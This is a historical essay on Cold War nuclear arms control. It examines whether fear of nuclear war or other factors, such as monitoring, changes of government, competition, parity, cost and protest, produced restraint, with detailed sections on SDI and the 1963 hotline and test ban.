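In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a group of outside experts review the secret evidence on Soviet strategic aims and compete with the agency's own analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the group, known as Team B, and Nitze was a member. It concluded that the CIA had underestimated Soviet ambitions and that Moscow sought superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war. That November Nitze helped launch the Committee on the Present Danger, named after a group that had campaigned for rearmament in the early 1950s. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts his "never-ending attacks" on President Carter, who had given him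 no post, and attributes them partly to spite.

The alarm centred on a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s. Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough that only part of the Soviet force could destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. An American president would then have to either give in or fire less accurate submarine missiles at Soviet cities, and the Soviets would respond by striking American cities. Critics answered that submarines and many bombers would survive, and that no Soviet leader could count on a president doing nothing. Both countries were therefore still vulnerable to retaliation, and the argument was about whether an American president would dare to retaliate.

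The main weapon this fear produced was the MX, a missile with ten warheads. Planners proposed to protect it by moving missiles among many shelters, or by packing silos so closely together that incoming warheads would interfere with one another. The United States eventually put 50 of them in existing silos, even though the fear had been that those silos were unsafe. This suggests that the air force and its supporters wanted an accurate new missile for its own sake, and not only to protect land-based missiles. Soviet planners later considered schemes similar to both of these for their own missiles, according to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*.

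Unlike the missile gap, this alarm was based on a real Soviet programme. The Soviet stockpile was overtaking the American one, and the invasion of Afghanistan made Team B's view of Soviet intentions easier to believe. The American buildup of these years improved the quality of the arsenal while its size fell, from 25,914 warheads in 1976 to 22,886 in 1982, by NNSA's figures.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

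In the other four episodes people mainly feared the rival. Ronald Reagan also feared nuclear war itself, and he disliked a peace that rested on mutual vulnerability. In the March 1983 speech that launched SDI, he asked whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them, and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." He later offered to share the technology with Moscow. Some of his officials valued SDI for other reasons, as a bargaining chip or a way to strain the Soviet economy, and the Pentagon later cited nuclear winter to support it. But Reagan's wish to escape the threat of nuclear war was an important reason SDI began.

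Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. They reasoned that a shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. In 1983, American intelligence analysts applied the same logic to Soviet defences. To Soviet officials, the shield and the new American missiles arriving in Europe together looked like a plan to overturn the balance. That suspicion was part of the background to the war scare that autumn.

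Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* criticises writing about SDI for relying almost entirely on American sources. Podvig instead uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's leadership. They show that in July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based missile defences and the other on weapons in space and anti-satellite weapons. The programmes aimed to have the technology ready by 1995, without any commitment to deploy it.

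After the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet leaders turned to cheaper ways of defeating a missile defence. Engineers studied rockets that would finish their boost phase before defences could hit them, and missiles that would rotate to spread the heat of a laser. They also designed a version of the heavy SS-18 missile with eight separate second stages, so the defence would face eight targets early in flight instead of one. Podvig (2013) argues that instead of persuading Moscow that missiles were futile, SDI had "exactly the opposite effect".

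Much of this work never went beyond planning. The Soviet Union never carried out the main package of missile countermeasures, which served as a contingency plan. A test spacecraft for a planned laser weapon failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work on its successor had stopped by September. Three projects reached flight tests by 1990: a missile with a gliding warhead and two anti-satellite systems. SDI never produced a workable missile defense.

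Some of the Soviet work blamed on SDI would have happened without it. The laser project dated from 1976, and the Soviet defence industry used the American programme to win money for projects it already wanted. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov found that the United States was unlikely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000, but the industry still asked for a large programme. The episode is strong evidence that one side's attempt to become safer alarmed the other, but the evidence that this alarm led to many new weapons is much weaker.

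The number of American warheads followed no single pattern after the four American alarms.

| Alarm | Warheads that year | Five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | 170 | 1,703 | Ten times as many |
| Sputnik, 1957 | 5,543 | 25,540 | 4.6 times as many |
| Team B, 1976 | 25,914 | 23,208 | 10 percent fewer |
| SDI speech, 1983 | 23,305 | 23,205 | Almost none |

Warhead totals don't measure improvements in accuracy and survivability, which were the point of the MX. Even so, the claim that fear drives buildup fits the 1950s much better than later decades, when the United States already had more warheads than it could easily find uses for. In the 1950s the government was frightened, but it also had growing factories and a new kind of weapon to put into production.

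### Fear of the rival, or of the war

People who believe that shared fear produced restraint reply that these were cases of fear of the rival, so they count against talk of a Soviet threat and not against talk of a common danger. The reply is convincing for the missile gap, the window of vulnerability and the Soviet buildup after Cuba. It also fits the narrower version of the backfire claim that Nathan Sears defended.

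Appeals to common danger had failed before, though. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, told the other members that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead." His plan would have put dangerous atomic work everywhere under an international authority, with inspectors and penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, of which it had nine that year, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. Baruch's plan would have required Stalin to stop his own bomb project and admit inspectors while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet proposal would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Stalin was doing. Neither government would risk going first, and the plan had failed by the end of the year.

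The reply can also become circular, as Sears's argument can, if historians infer the kind of fear from the weapons or the treaty that followed. They can avoid this by using records made before the decision to find out what the frightened person thought would make the country safe. Nitze wanted American strength to come before negotiations even before NSC-68 had any funding. Fermi and Rabi objected to the hydrogen bomb regardless of who owned it. Anyone who read both sets of papers in early 1950 could have told the two fears apart and correctly predicted which policy each would lead people to support.

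Yet some people held both fears at once. NSC-68 expressed a fear of the situation itself, warning that two large atomic arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war," but it still recommended building up. When Truman announced work on the hydrogen bomb, he looked forward to international control. Reagan is the hardest case for the reply. His own words in 1983 suggest that he feared nuclear war and wanted both countries free of it, yet he chose a remedy that Moscow had reason to see as an attempt to gain an advantage.

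Fear of the rival can often be distinguished from fear of war in advance, but the distinction predicts less than its defenders need. Fear of the rival was a fairly reliable sign that a leader would favour more weapons. Fear of war made agreement possible, but a leader who felt it might still seek safety in a form the other side could not accept. That fear was also hard to recognise from outside. The American government kept NSC-68 secret until 1975, and Soviet officials in 1983 had no dependable way to tell whether Reagan meant what he said.

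## The case that restraint had other causes

American and Soviet leaders feared nuclear war for most of the Cold War, but they reached agreements only in some years and limited only some weapons. Such a steady fear cannot explain that pattern by itself. Several scholars have looked at factors that changed more from year to year: how well each side could watch the other, who was in power, which weapons each side was good at building, how equal the two forces were, what they cost, and how much domestic opposition they met.

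### Monitoring

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why governments seldom agree to limit weapons, even though weapons are expensive and two rivals could often keep the same balance of power with fewer of them. They think the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, is incomplete, because a government can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in, and they want to know why governments so often refuse to do so.

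Their answer is that inspectors learn too much. The argument runs as follows.

1. A state will accept limits only if it has a good enough chance of catching its rival cheating. Otherwise the rival will cheat.
2. If satellites and spies give it that chance, the two sides can sign without admitting anyone. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal.
3. If satellites and spies are not enough, the rival has to cooperate, for example by admitting inspectors. This is an open deal.
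4. Inspectors looking for banned missiles may also find out where the permitted ones are and how to attack them. The inspecting state might then do better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned.
5. An open deal is therefore possible only if some level of inspection is intrusive enough to deter cheating but not so intrusive that it exposes the inspected state. If no such level exists, both sides keep arming, even if both sincerely want limits.

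Coe and Vaynman prove that without the problem in step 4 an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

A simplified version of their mathematics shows how much monitoring a deal needs. In each period a secret weapons programme costs k and has a chance λ of success, which would be worth G to the cheat. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. A state that complies receives a reward S, paid for by what the two sides save by not racing. It loses S if the rival catches it or if the new weapon appears. Leaving aside the lower value of future payoffs, cheating does not pay when

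(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

With the invented values λ = 0.1, k = 1, G = 100 and S = 20, the rival needs about a 39 percent chance of detection in each period. If satellites provide only 20 percent, inspectors must supply the rest. A deal would be possible with a state that could safely allow a 50 percent chance of detection, but not with one that could safely allow only 30 percent. Doubling G to 200 raises the required chance to 94 percent.

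Officials on both sides recognised the problem early. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 study in which the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union fewer places to hide weapons but also disclose more American secrets. Soviet diplomats made a similar point at the United Nations in 1959.

The appendix also compares a failed negotiation with a successful one. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept Soviet inspectors either. SALT I succeeded in 1972 because by then satellites could verify compliance. Satellites could reliably observe silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarine launch tubes.

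Fear does not explain that choice well. A government worried about nuclear war would want to limit warheads, or whichever weapons most encouraged a first strike, whether or not they were visible from space. The trade-off also helps explain why the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. Instruments could not always distinguish those tests from earthquakes, and Washington wanted more inspections than Moscow would allow.

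The comparison between 1964 and 1972 is less clear-cut than it looks. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so the later change was in how much they could detect and how much officials trusted them. The freeze proposed in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with far fewer weapons than the United States, which was reason enough to refuse it. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge this only in a footnote.

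Better evidence for the trade-off comes from outside the Cold War. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. Britain resisted inspections of armies and air forces, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks were. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors even though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to sites including his palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

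The theory does not apply to the hotline, which limited no weapons and gave neither side anything to inspect.

### Changes of government

Satellites improved gradually, but agreements came in clusters. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), looks for the reason in each country's domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her broad definition includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

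Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest makes a government harder to predict, although political scientists usually treat such uncertainty as a cause of conflict. A state that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat has no reason to negotiate. If the rival's new leader lowers that estimate to 50 percent, an agreement may be worth trying, even though the state knows nothing good about him yet. Vaynman calls this path "risking." It leads to intensive monitoring, because the state still thinks its rival may well cheat.

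Her other path, "hedging," applies to states that already expect each other to cooperate and so have no formal agreement. When upheaval makes one of them less predictable, they put their understanding in writing. They usually choose light monitoring, such as exchanging reports, because they still do not expect much cheating.

In her 2014 dissertation, Vaynman statistically analyzed agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. She found that leadership change and unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. Her main Cold War case is the INF Treaty, which she links to American uncertainty about Gorbachev.

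If Vaynman is right, agreements should tend to follow political upheaval whether or not there has been a scare. Several Cold War cases do not fit this pattern. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in office for more than two years when they agreed to the test ban. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, but no new arms limit followed until 1987. The withdrawals of autumn 1991 came soon after a failed coup in Moscow, but they were not a formal agreement of the kind Vaynman counts. These cases do not refute her, because she claims only that upheaval makes agreements more likely on average. But an average over two centuries is a weak guide to why two governments signed a particular treaty.

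### Arms control as competition

Governments may also negotiate to compete. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. A government seeking advantage wants terms that hurt its rival more than itself. Two such governments can still sign the same treaty if each gains something different from it, or if each expects future developments to favour it.

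Maurer's main example is the ABM Treaty, which many people see as a joint decision to accept mutual vulnerability. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics would eventually produce much better missile defences than the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 they wanted to install the Safeguard system at twelve sites. That August the Senate split evenly on the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie in its favour. By autumn Laird and Packard doubted that Congress would pay for the rest, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to as few sites as Congress would fund for the United States.

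The Defense Department changed its position when Congress seemed more willing to fund missile defences, and in 1971 it insisted on four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, concluded that Moscow would accept only equal numbers, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed two sites each. The treaty also permitted research on new kinds of defence and let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his allies saw the treaty as a way to hold off Soviet defences until American politics became more favourable.

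William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency, wanted the limits for a different reason. They thought missile defences would upset the balance between the two countries. Kissinger's view was somewhere in between. In May 1969 he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best."

Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), reads the whole decade in a similar way and calls Cold War arms control "a wildly popular show about nothing." He argues that if American leaders had believed mutual vulnerability made extra weapons useless, far-reaching agreements should have come easily. But ten years of SALT produced little more than very high caps, apart perhaps from the ABM Treaty, while the United States invested in missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet ones in their silos.

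Green explains the pattern by what he calls comparative constitutional fitness, meaning how well each country's political system equips it to race or to bargain. The United States was good at advanced technology but had trouble getting Congress to pay for large numbers of weapons, so its leaders tried to cap numbers and compete on quality. One of his documents, quoted in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), records a later defence secretary, James Schlesinger, telling his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive because "they increase the problems of verification." This suggests that making limits work was not Schlesinger's main aim.

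On the competitive reading, each side would try to keep its best weapons out of a treaty and then put more effort into them. SALT I largely fits this pattern. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967, so a cap on silos did little to constrain it, and it could still put several warheads on each missile, a technology in which it led. But if this was a strategy, it worked badly. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a working paper published by the Wilson Center, treats multiple warheads as a mistake by Nixon and Kissinger and concludes that SALT I spurred the arms race. The Soviet Union soon had multiple-warhead missiles too, and they helped create the "window of vulnerability" that alarmed Nitze and his allies.

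In the same roundtable, Charles Glaser argues that American forces were never as vulnerable as Green suggests and that Green underestimates the military's influence on arms control policy. Fiona Cunningham finds little sign that American leaders had worked out how a nuclear advantage would help them in a crisis. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of the Nitze biography, attributes SALT to a simpler motive, Nixon and Kissinger's desire for a deal as part of détente.

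Most of the evidence for this reading is also American. Maurer and Green show that some powerful people in Washington tried to limit the kinds of arms competition they expected to lose. It is much less certain that Soviet leaders did the same, and Maurer describes the evidence on their motives as limited and mixed.

### Parity, cost and protest

A state far behind has good reason to refuse a cap, and a state far ahead has little reason to offer an equal one. If parity drives restraint, limits on numbers will come when forces are roughly equal, with or without a recent scare. This explanation fits SALT better than fear does. By 1972 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles, although it still had only a little over half as many warheads.

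Parity explains when equal limits become acceptable, but not why anyone wants them. Equal rivals can keep racing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1972. The test ban also didn't require parity, since the two countries signed it while the United States was far ahead. The ban did not cap either side's weapons, so the Soviet Union could accept it and still try to catch up.

Governments also had a financial motive for restraint. In the mid-1960s President Johnson was paying for both the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and he wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences. Military spending was a heavier burden on the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated in 1978 that it took 11 to 13 percent of Soviet national output, and independent scholars put it at 15 to 17 percent in the late 1980s. These estimates come from different sources, so they do not prove that the share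 rose.

If cost was the main cause, governments should have limited their most expensive programmes first, and done so when budgets were tight. The ABM Treaty fits this pattern, but the hotline saved no money, and military spending had been a heavy burden on the Soviet Union for decades before the treaties of 1987 and 1991. Green adds that a government that only wants to save money can stop building without a treaty. Johnson's case suggests that it might still want one for domestic political reasons. He feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited American defences alone, and a joint limit would have protected him.

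Protest is the hardest cause to separate from fear, because many protesters were afraid of fallout or nuclear war. But the fear explanation requires leaders in both countries to have been afraid, whereas protest can work through voters in one country even if its president is calm. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf has made the fullest case that protest did work this way, in a study of how it affected American decisions to enter arms talks.

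If protest was decisive, Washington should have moved when public pressure was strong, and the terms should have addressed the public's main concern. The test ban fits this well because it reduced fallout. SALT's timing fits less well, since Maurer places the major waves of anti-nuclear protest in the 1950s and 1980s. Congressional opposition did shape the ABM Treaty's terms, but through Laird and Packard, who wanted more missile defences.

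### Motive and opportunity

Fear and these other causes can both contribute to restraint. Coe and Vaynman assume that two states would gain from a limit and ask what stops them from agreeing to one. Fear of nuclear war is one reason they might gain, and greater fear could make a treaty possible despite poor monitoring, without any new technology. In the example above, suppose leaders come to see an unrestrained arms race as more dangerous, so that S doubles from 20 to 40 while G stays at 100. The required chance of detection drops from 39 percent to 14 percent, so satellites that provide a 20 percent chance are now good enough.

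Monitoring, parity and changes of government are consistent with fear being the motive for restraint, since they could have given leaders the opportunity to act on it. Cost and competitive advantage do not fit this explanation because they are motives themselves. Laird's support for a strict ABM Treaty did not require any fear of nuclear war. But a treaty's supporters can have different motives, and Rogers and Smith might have failed without him.

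The best test of whether fear caused restraint is a case in which a scare occurred and little else changed, and the agreements of 1963 come closest. Both leaders were still in office, and satellites and the balance of forces were much the same as before the Cuban crisis, although Soviet worries about West Germany acquiring nuclear weapons may also have mattered. SALT I is nearly the opposite case. It followed no recent scare, but satellites had improved, the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles, and Congress had turned against missile defences. The INF Treaty of 1987 is much harder to attribute to any one cause, because by then the Soviet Union had a new leader, a strained economy and a different view of inspections, as well as the memory of a recent war scare.

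## What the Cuban Missile Crisis contributed to the hotline and the 1963 test ban

The agreements of 1963 are the most favorable cases for the fear explanation. The hotline came less than eight months after the Cuban crisis and the test ban a little over nine, and Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had managed the crisis, approved both. But each government had already proposed versions of both measures before October 1962, so if fear mattered, it must have changed what they were willing to accept.

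### What the crisis taught the two leaders

Some of the danger of October 1962 cannot have influenced Kennedy because he did not know about it. On 27 October American warships dropped depth charges around B-59, a Soviet submarine that had been out of contact with Moscow for several days. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear weapon. An officer on board later said that the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but that another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to surface instead. *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, retells this account, which depends on that officer's memory.

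Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew about two incidents involving American U-2 spy planes. Soviet forces shot one down over Cuba, killing the pilot, and officials in Washington wrongly assumed that Moscow had ordered it. The other strayed over northeastern Siberia. Khrushchev complained in his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962* that the plane could easily have been mistaken for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step." Kennedy explained that the pilot had lost his way while collecting air samples from Soviet nuclear tests.

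Messages between Moscow and Washington were slow. A messenger brought Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the text reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours later. Two days later, Khrushchev announced on Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy answered the broadcast because the official text had not arrived.

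Messages could be misleading as well as slow. Kennedy took an earlier letter from Khrushchev, which condemned the American blockade, to mean that Soviet ships would try to run it. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), Khrushchev had ordered the ships to turn back before he sent the letter, so a faster link would only have delivered a misleading message sooner.

Khrushchev and Kennedy both wrote about losing control. In his letter of 26 October, Khrushchev warned that if war broke out "it would not be in our power to stop it" (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). He compared the crisis to a knot in a rope that grew tighter as each side pulled. He also told Kennedy that they both understood that an attack would bring the same destruction in return, which comes close to saying that they perceived the same threat. Kennedy wrote in his reply of 28 October that events "could have become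 unmanageable" (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). These passages support Blight's view that the leaders feared a war neither wanted.

Khrushchev's and Kennedy's statements to each other are limited evidence of fear, because both men were also bargaining. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October insisted that the missiles in Cuba were defensive and asked for a promise not to invade the island, so he had reason to stress the danger. He had also used similar language before the crisis, writing in September that sinking a Soviet ship would be "the beginning of war." At a White House meeting, Kennedy called it "insane" that two men on opposite sides of the world could decide to end civilisation. That remark, which the JFK Library quotes, is better evidence because he was not addressing Khrushchev.

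Others in Washington drew a different lesson from the crisis. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* reports that the American security agencies credited an "integrated use of national power" with forcing the Soviet Union to back down. Only a few White House aides knew that Kennedy had also traded away the American missiles in Turkey. Officials who drew this lesson had no obvious reason to want limits on weapons, and neither did officials in Moscow who said "Remember Cuba?" to argue for more missiles.

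### The hotline

The strategist Thomas Schelling had suggested a direct link in 1958, four years before the crisis. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, which reproduces the official American account, traces the proposals that followed. In September 1961 Kennedy's disarmament programme listed "failure of communication" among the risks of war that an international commission might study. In April 1962 an American draft treaty called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government, and in July the Soviet Union added improved communications to its own draft.

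Both drafts were plans for general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate its measures against accidental war from the rest of its programme. A communications link therefore had to wait until the two sides agreed to disarm. On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis, an American working paper proposed a link as one of several measures that governments could adopt separately. The Soviet Union accepted, and the two sides signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963.

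The crisis is the most convincing explanation for that change. The rival causes explain little of it, because the hotline was inexpensive, required no inspectors and gave neither side a military advantage. It also addressed a problem that both leaders had just experienced. But the idea did not come from the crisis, and Washington might eventually have proposed a separate agreement anyway.

Films and popular histories often show a red telephone, and *Nuclear Close Calls* calls the hotline "a direct telephone link." It actually carried written messages by teleprinter. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, according to Det danske Fredsakademi. FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) gives the operating rules:

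- Each government kept its own end working at all times and promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.
- Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each supplied the other with four sets of printing equipment for its language.
- Encoding machines protected the messages. Each side prepared the key tapes needed to read its own messages and handed them to the other side's embassy in its own capital.

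During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean, so that Moscow would not mistake them for preparations to intervene. The two governments used it again during the 1973 war and modernised it in 1971 and 1984. These decisions show that leaders of both countries valued the hotline, but not that it prevented a war.

### The test ban before October 1962

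The test ban has a longer history. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese) calls the first Soviet proposal, in 1955, propaganda because it came with a demand to close all foreign military bases. Serious work began in 1958, when scientists from both sides met in Geneva to decide how to detect secret tests. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing and began negotiating a permanent ban.

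By the spring of 1960 American, British and Soviet negotiators had agreed on an outline. A treaty would forbid all tests except small underground ones, which a temporary moratorium would cover. They still had to settle how many inspections to allow and how long the moratorium would last. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed before the leaders could try to settle these points. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States soon did the same. Two confrontations had set back the test ban, which counts against any general claim that danger produces restraint.

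Days after the first Soviet explosion, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone, without inspections. Khrushchev refused anything less than a complete ban. A year later he moved most of the way toward their position. *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), his letter of 28 September, offered a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and water, provided that both sides also held no underground tests for a fixed period, such as five years, while they negotiated over them. If the United States meant to continue testing underground, he wrote, it was "impossible to agree."

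Kennedy replied on 8 October 1962, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He said he could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if the talks on underground tests failed. But he thought the two sides were "within striking distance" of a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and he hoped to have it by 1 January 1963. On 14 October, an American plane photographed the missile sites in Cuba.

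The treaty signed in August 1963 therefore differed from Khrushchev's offer before the crisis mainly in leaving both sides free to keep testing underground. *Nuclear Close Calls* illustrates the effect of the crisis with a statement Khrushchev made days after it ended, accepting a ban in three environments. But he had already offered that in September, with a condition he did not drop until July 1963.

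### Three inspections or seven

After the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev first tried for a complete test ban. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that the settlement over Cuba had made it possible to "solve a far simpler question," and offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. According to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Khrushchev thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov that two to four would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev considered his offer a serious concession, but then learned that the Americans wanted more inspections.

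The two sides' positions on the yearly number of inspections moved as follows.

| Date | Western demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 1961 | 12 to 20 | Usually 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, if the ban left out underground tests | None |

The number of inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the unclear sites. American officials calculated that 20 inspections a year would cover about a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 such tremors a year.

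If five of those 100 tremors were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, the chance of catching at least one test would be 14 percent with three inspections, 31 percent with seven and 68 percent with 20. In practice, inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious sites. Washington needed only a chance of detection high enough to discourage cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five.

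Khrushchev saw each inspection as an opportunity to spy. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, and it persisted after the crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just come close to war and were writing to each other directly, but they could not settle a difference of four or five inspections a year.

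### Dropping the underground tests

In April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan proposed sending senior representatives to Moscow. In their joint letter, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they acknowledged that the talks had reached "an impasse." Khrushchev eventually agreed, and Kennedy announced the meeting on 10 June in a speech at American University. He also called for an end to the Cold War and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the speech and let its newspapers print the text. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

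The speech could have given Khrushchev evidence that the other side had drawn the same conclusion about the danger, which the third step in the fear explanation requires. Kennedy's promise to stop atmospheric tests was also more credible than words alone, because the whole world would see if he broke it. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a test ban in three environments without a moratorium on underground tests.

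Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the argument over inspections, because the tests it still covered were hard to hide. Explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris that aircraft can collect outside the testing country. The U-2 that strayed over Siberia had been trying to collect such debris. Other instruments detect the sound and the electromagnetic signal. Khrushchev had noted in September 1962 that Washington no longer asked for international inspection of tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water.

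At the first meeting in Moscow, on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had once offered. He said American promises not to spy were like a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the American and British negotiators, said their governments preferred a complete ban but would accept a partial one. The three sides finished the text in ten days.

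Kennedy still needed the Senate's approval, which he could not expect to get if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed the treaty. In April they had told him that only an energetic programme of tests "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Kimball and Boese write that Kennedy won their support by promising extensive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

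### Fallout, China and Germany

Public alarm about fallout explains the terms of the treaty better than fear of war does. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and in 1959 scientists found radioactive deposits in American wheat and milk. Burr and Montford cite a later government study that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. A treaty against fallout would ban explosions in the open but could allow them deep underground, as this one did. Kennedy gave fallout as a reason for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater on 8 October 1962, before he knew about the missiles in Cuba.

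Fear of fallout does less to explain why the test ban came in 1963. People had worried about fallout for nine years by then, and the worry did not always lead them to oppose testing. In July 1961, after more than two years without American or Soviet tests, a Gallup poll found that Americans approved of testing by two to one. The four nuclear powers then conducted a record 178 tests in 1962, which gave the public a new reason for concern, but the missile crisis happened the same year, so the timing of the treaty does not show which mattered more.

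Kennedy was very worried that China would build a nuclear bomb. He hoped a test ban would pressure China and other countries not to build nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. He told Harriman to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, arguing that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb.

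Khrushchev may still have wanted the treaty because of China. Moscow and Beijing were competing for leadership of the communist movement, and their quarrel worsened during the talks. In a *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* on 18 July, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev wanted almost every country to sign in order to isolate China. This could explain why he dropped his condition in the summer of 1963 and not the previous autumn. But Harriman was guessing at Soviet motives from a few conversations, and he called his theory "too nebulous" to guide the negotiations.

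The historian Marc Trachtenberg places the treaty in a longer argument about Germany. According to the Kirkus Reviews summary of his book *A Constructed Peace*, he treats Germany's place in Europe as the central problem of the early Cold War and finds that a settlement emerged after the Cuban crisis. In this reading, the United States would keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union would accept the existing arrangements in Central Europe, including the Western presence in Berlin. A test ban suited this bargain because it discouraged more countries from becoming nuclear powers.

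The negotiating records partly support him. Soviet diplomats repeatedly raised the danger of a West German bomb, and Khrushchev asked in Moscow for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. Time's *Cold War* reported that the West German government feared that the treaty and such a pact would give East Germany more diplomatic standing. But Khrushchev signed without the pact and before the two sides had settled the German nuclear question. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that they were still negotiating over West Germany's access to NATO's nuclear weapons between 1964 and 1966.

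If Trachtenberg is right, the crisis may have helped by teaching Khrushchev about American resolve rather than through shared fear. Having just failed to change the balance by putting missiles in Cuba, he may have concluded that he could not force the Western powers out of Berlin either. This explanation would fit what the American security agencies believed about the crisis.

### What the ban restrained

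The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere. They had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and the United States and the Soviet Union together had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Fallout decreased greatly, even though France and China never signed. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s, and China conducted 23 between 1964 and 1980.

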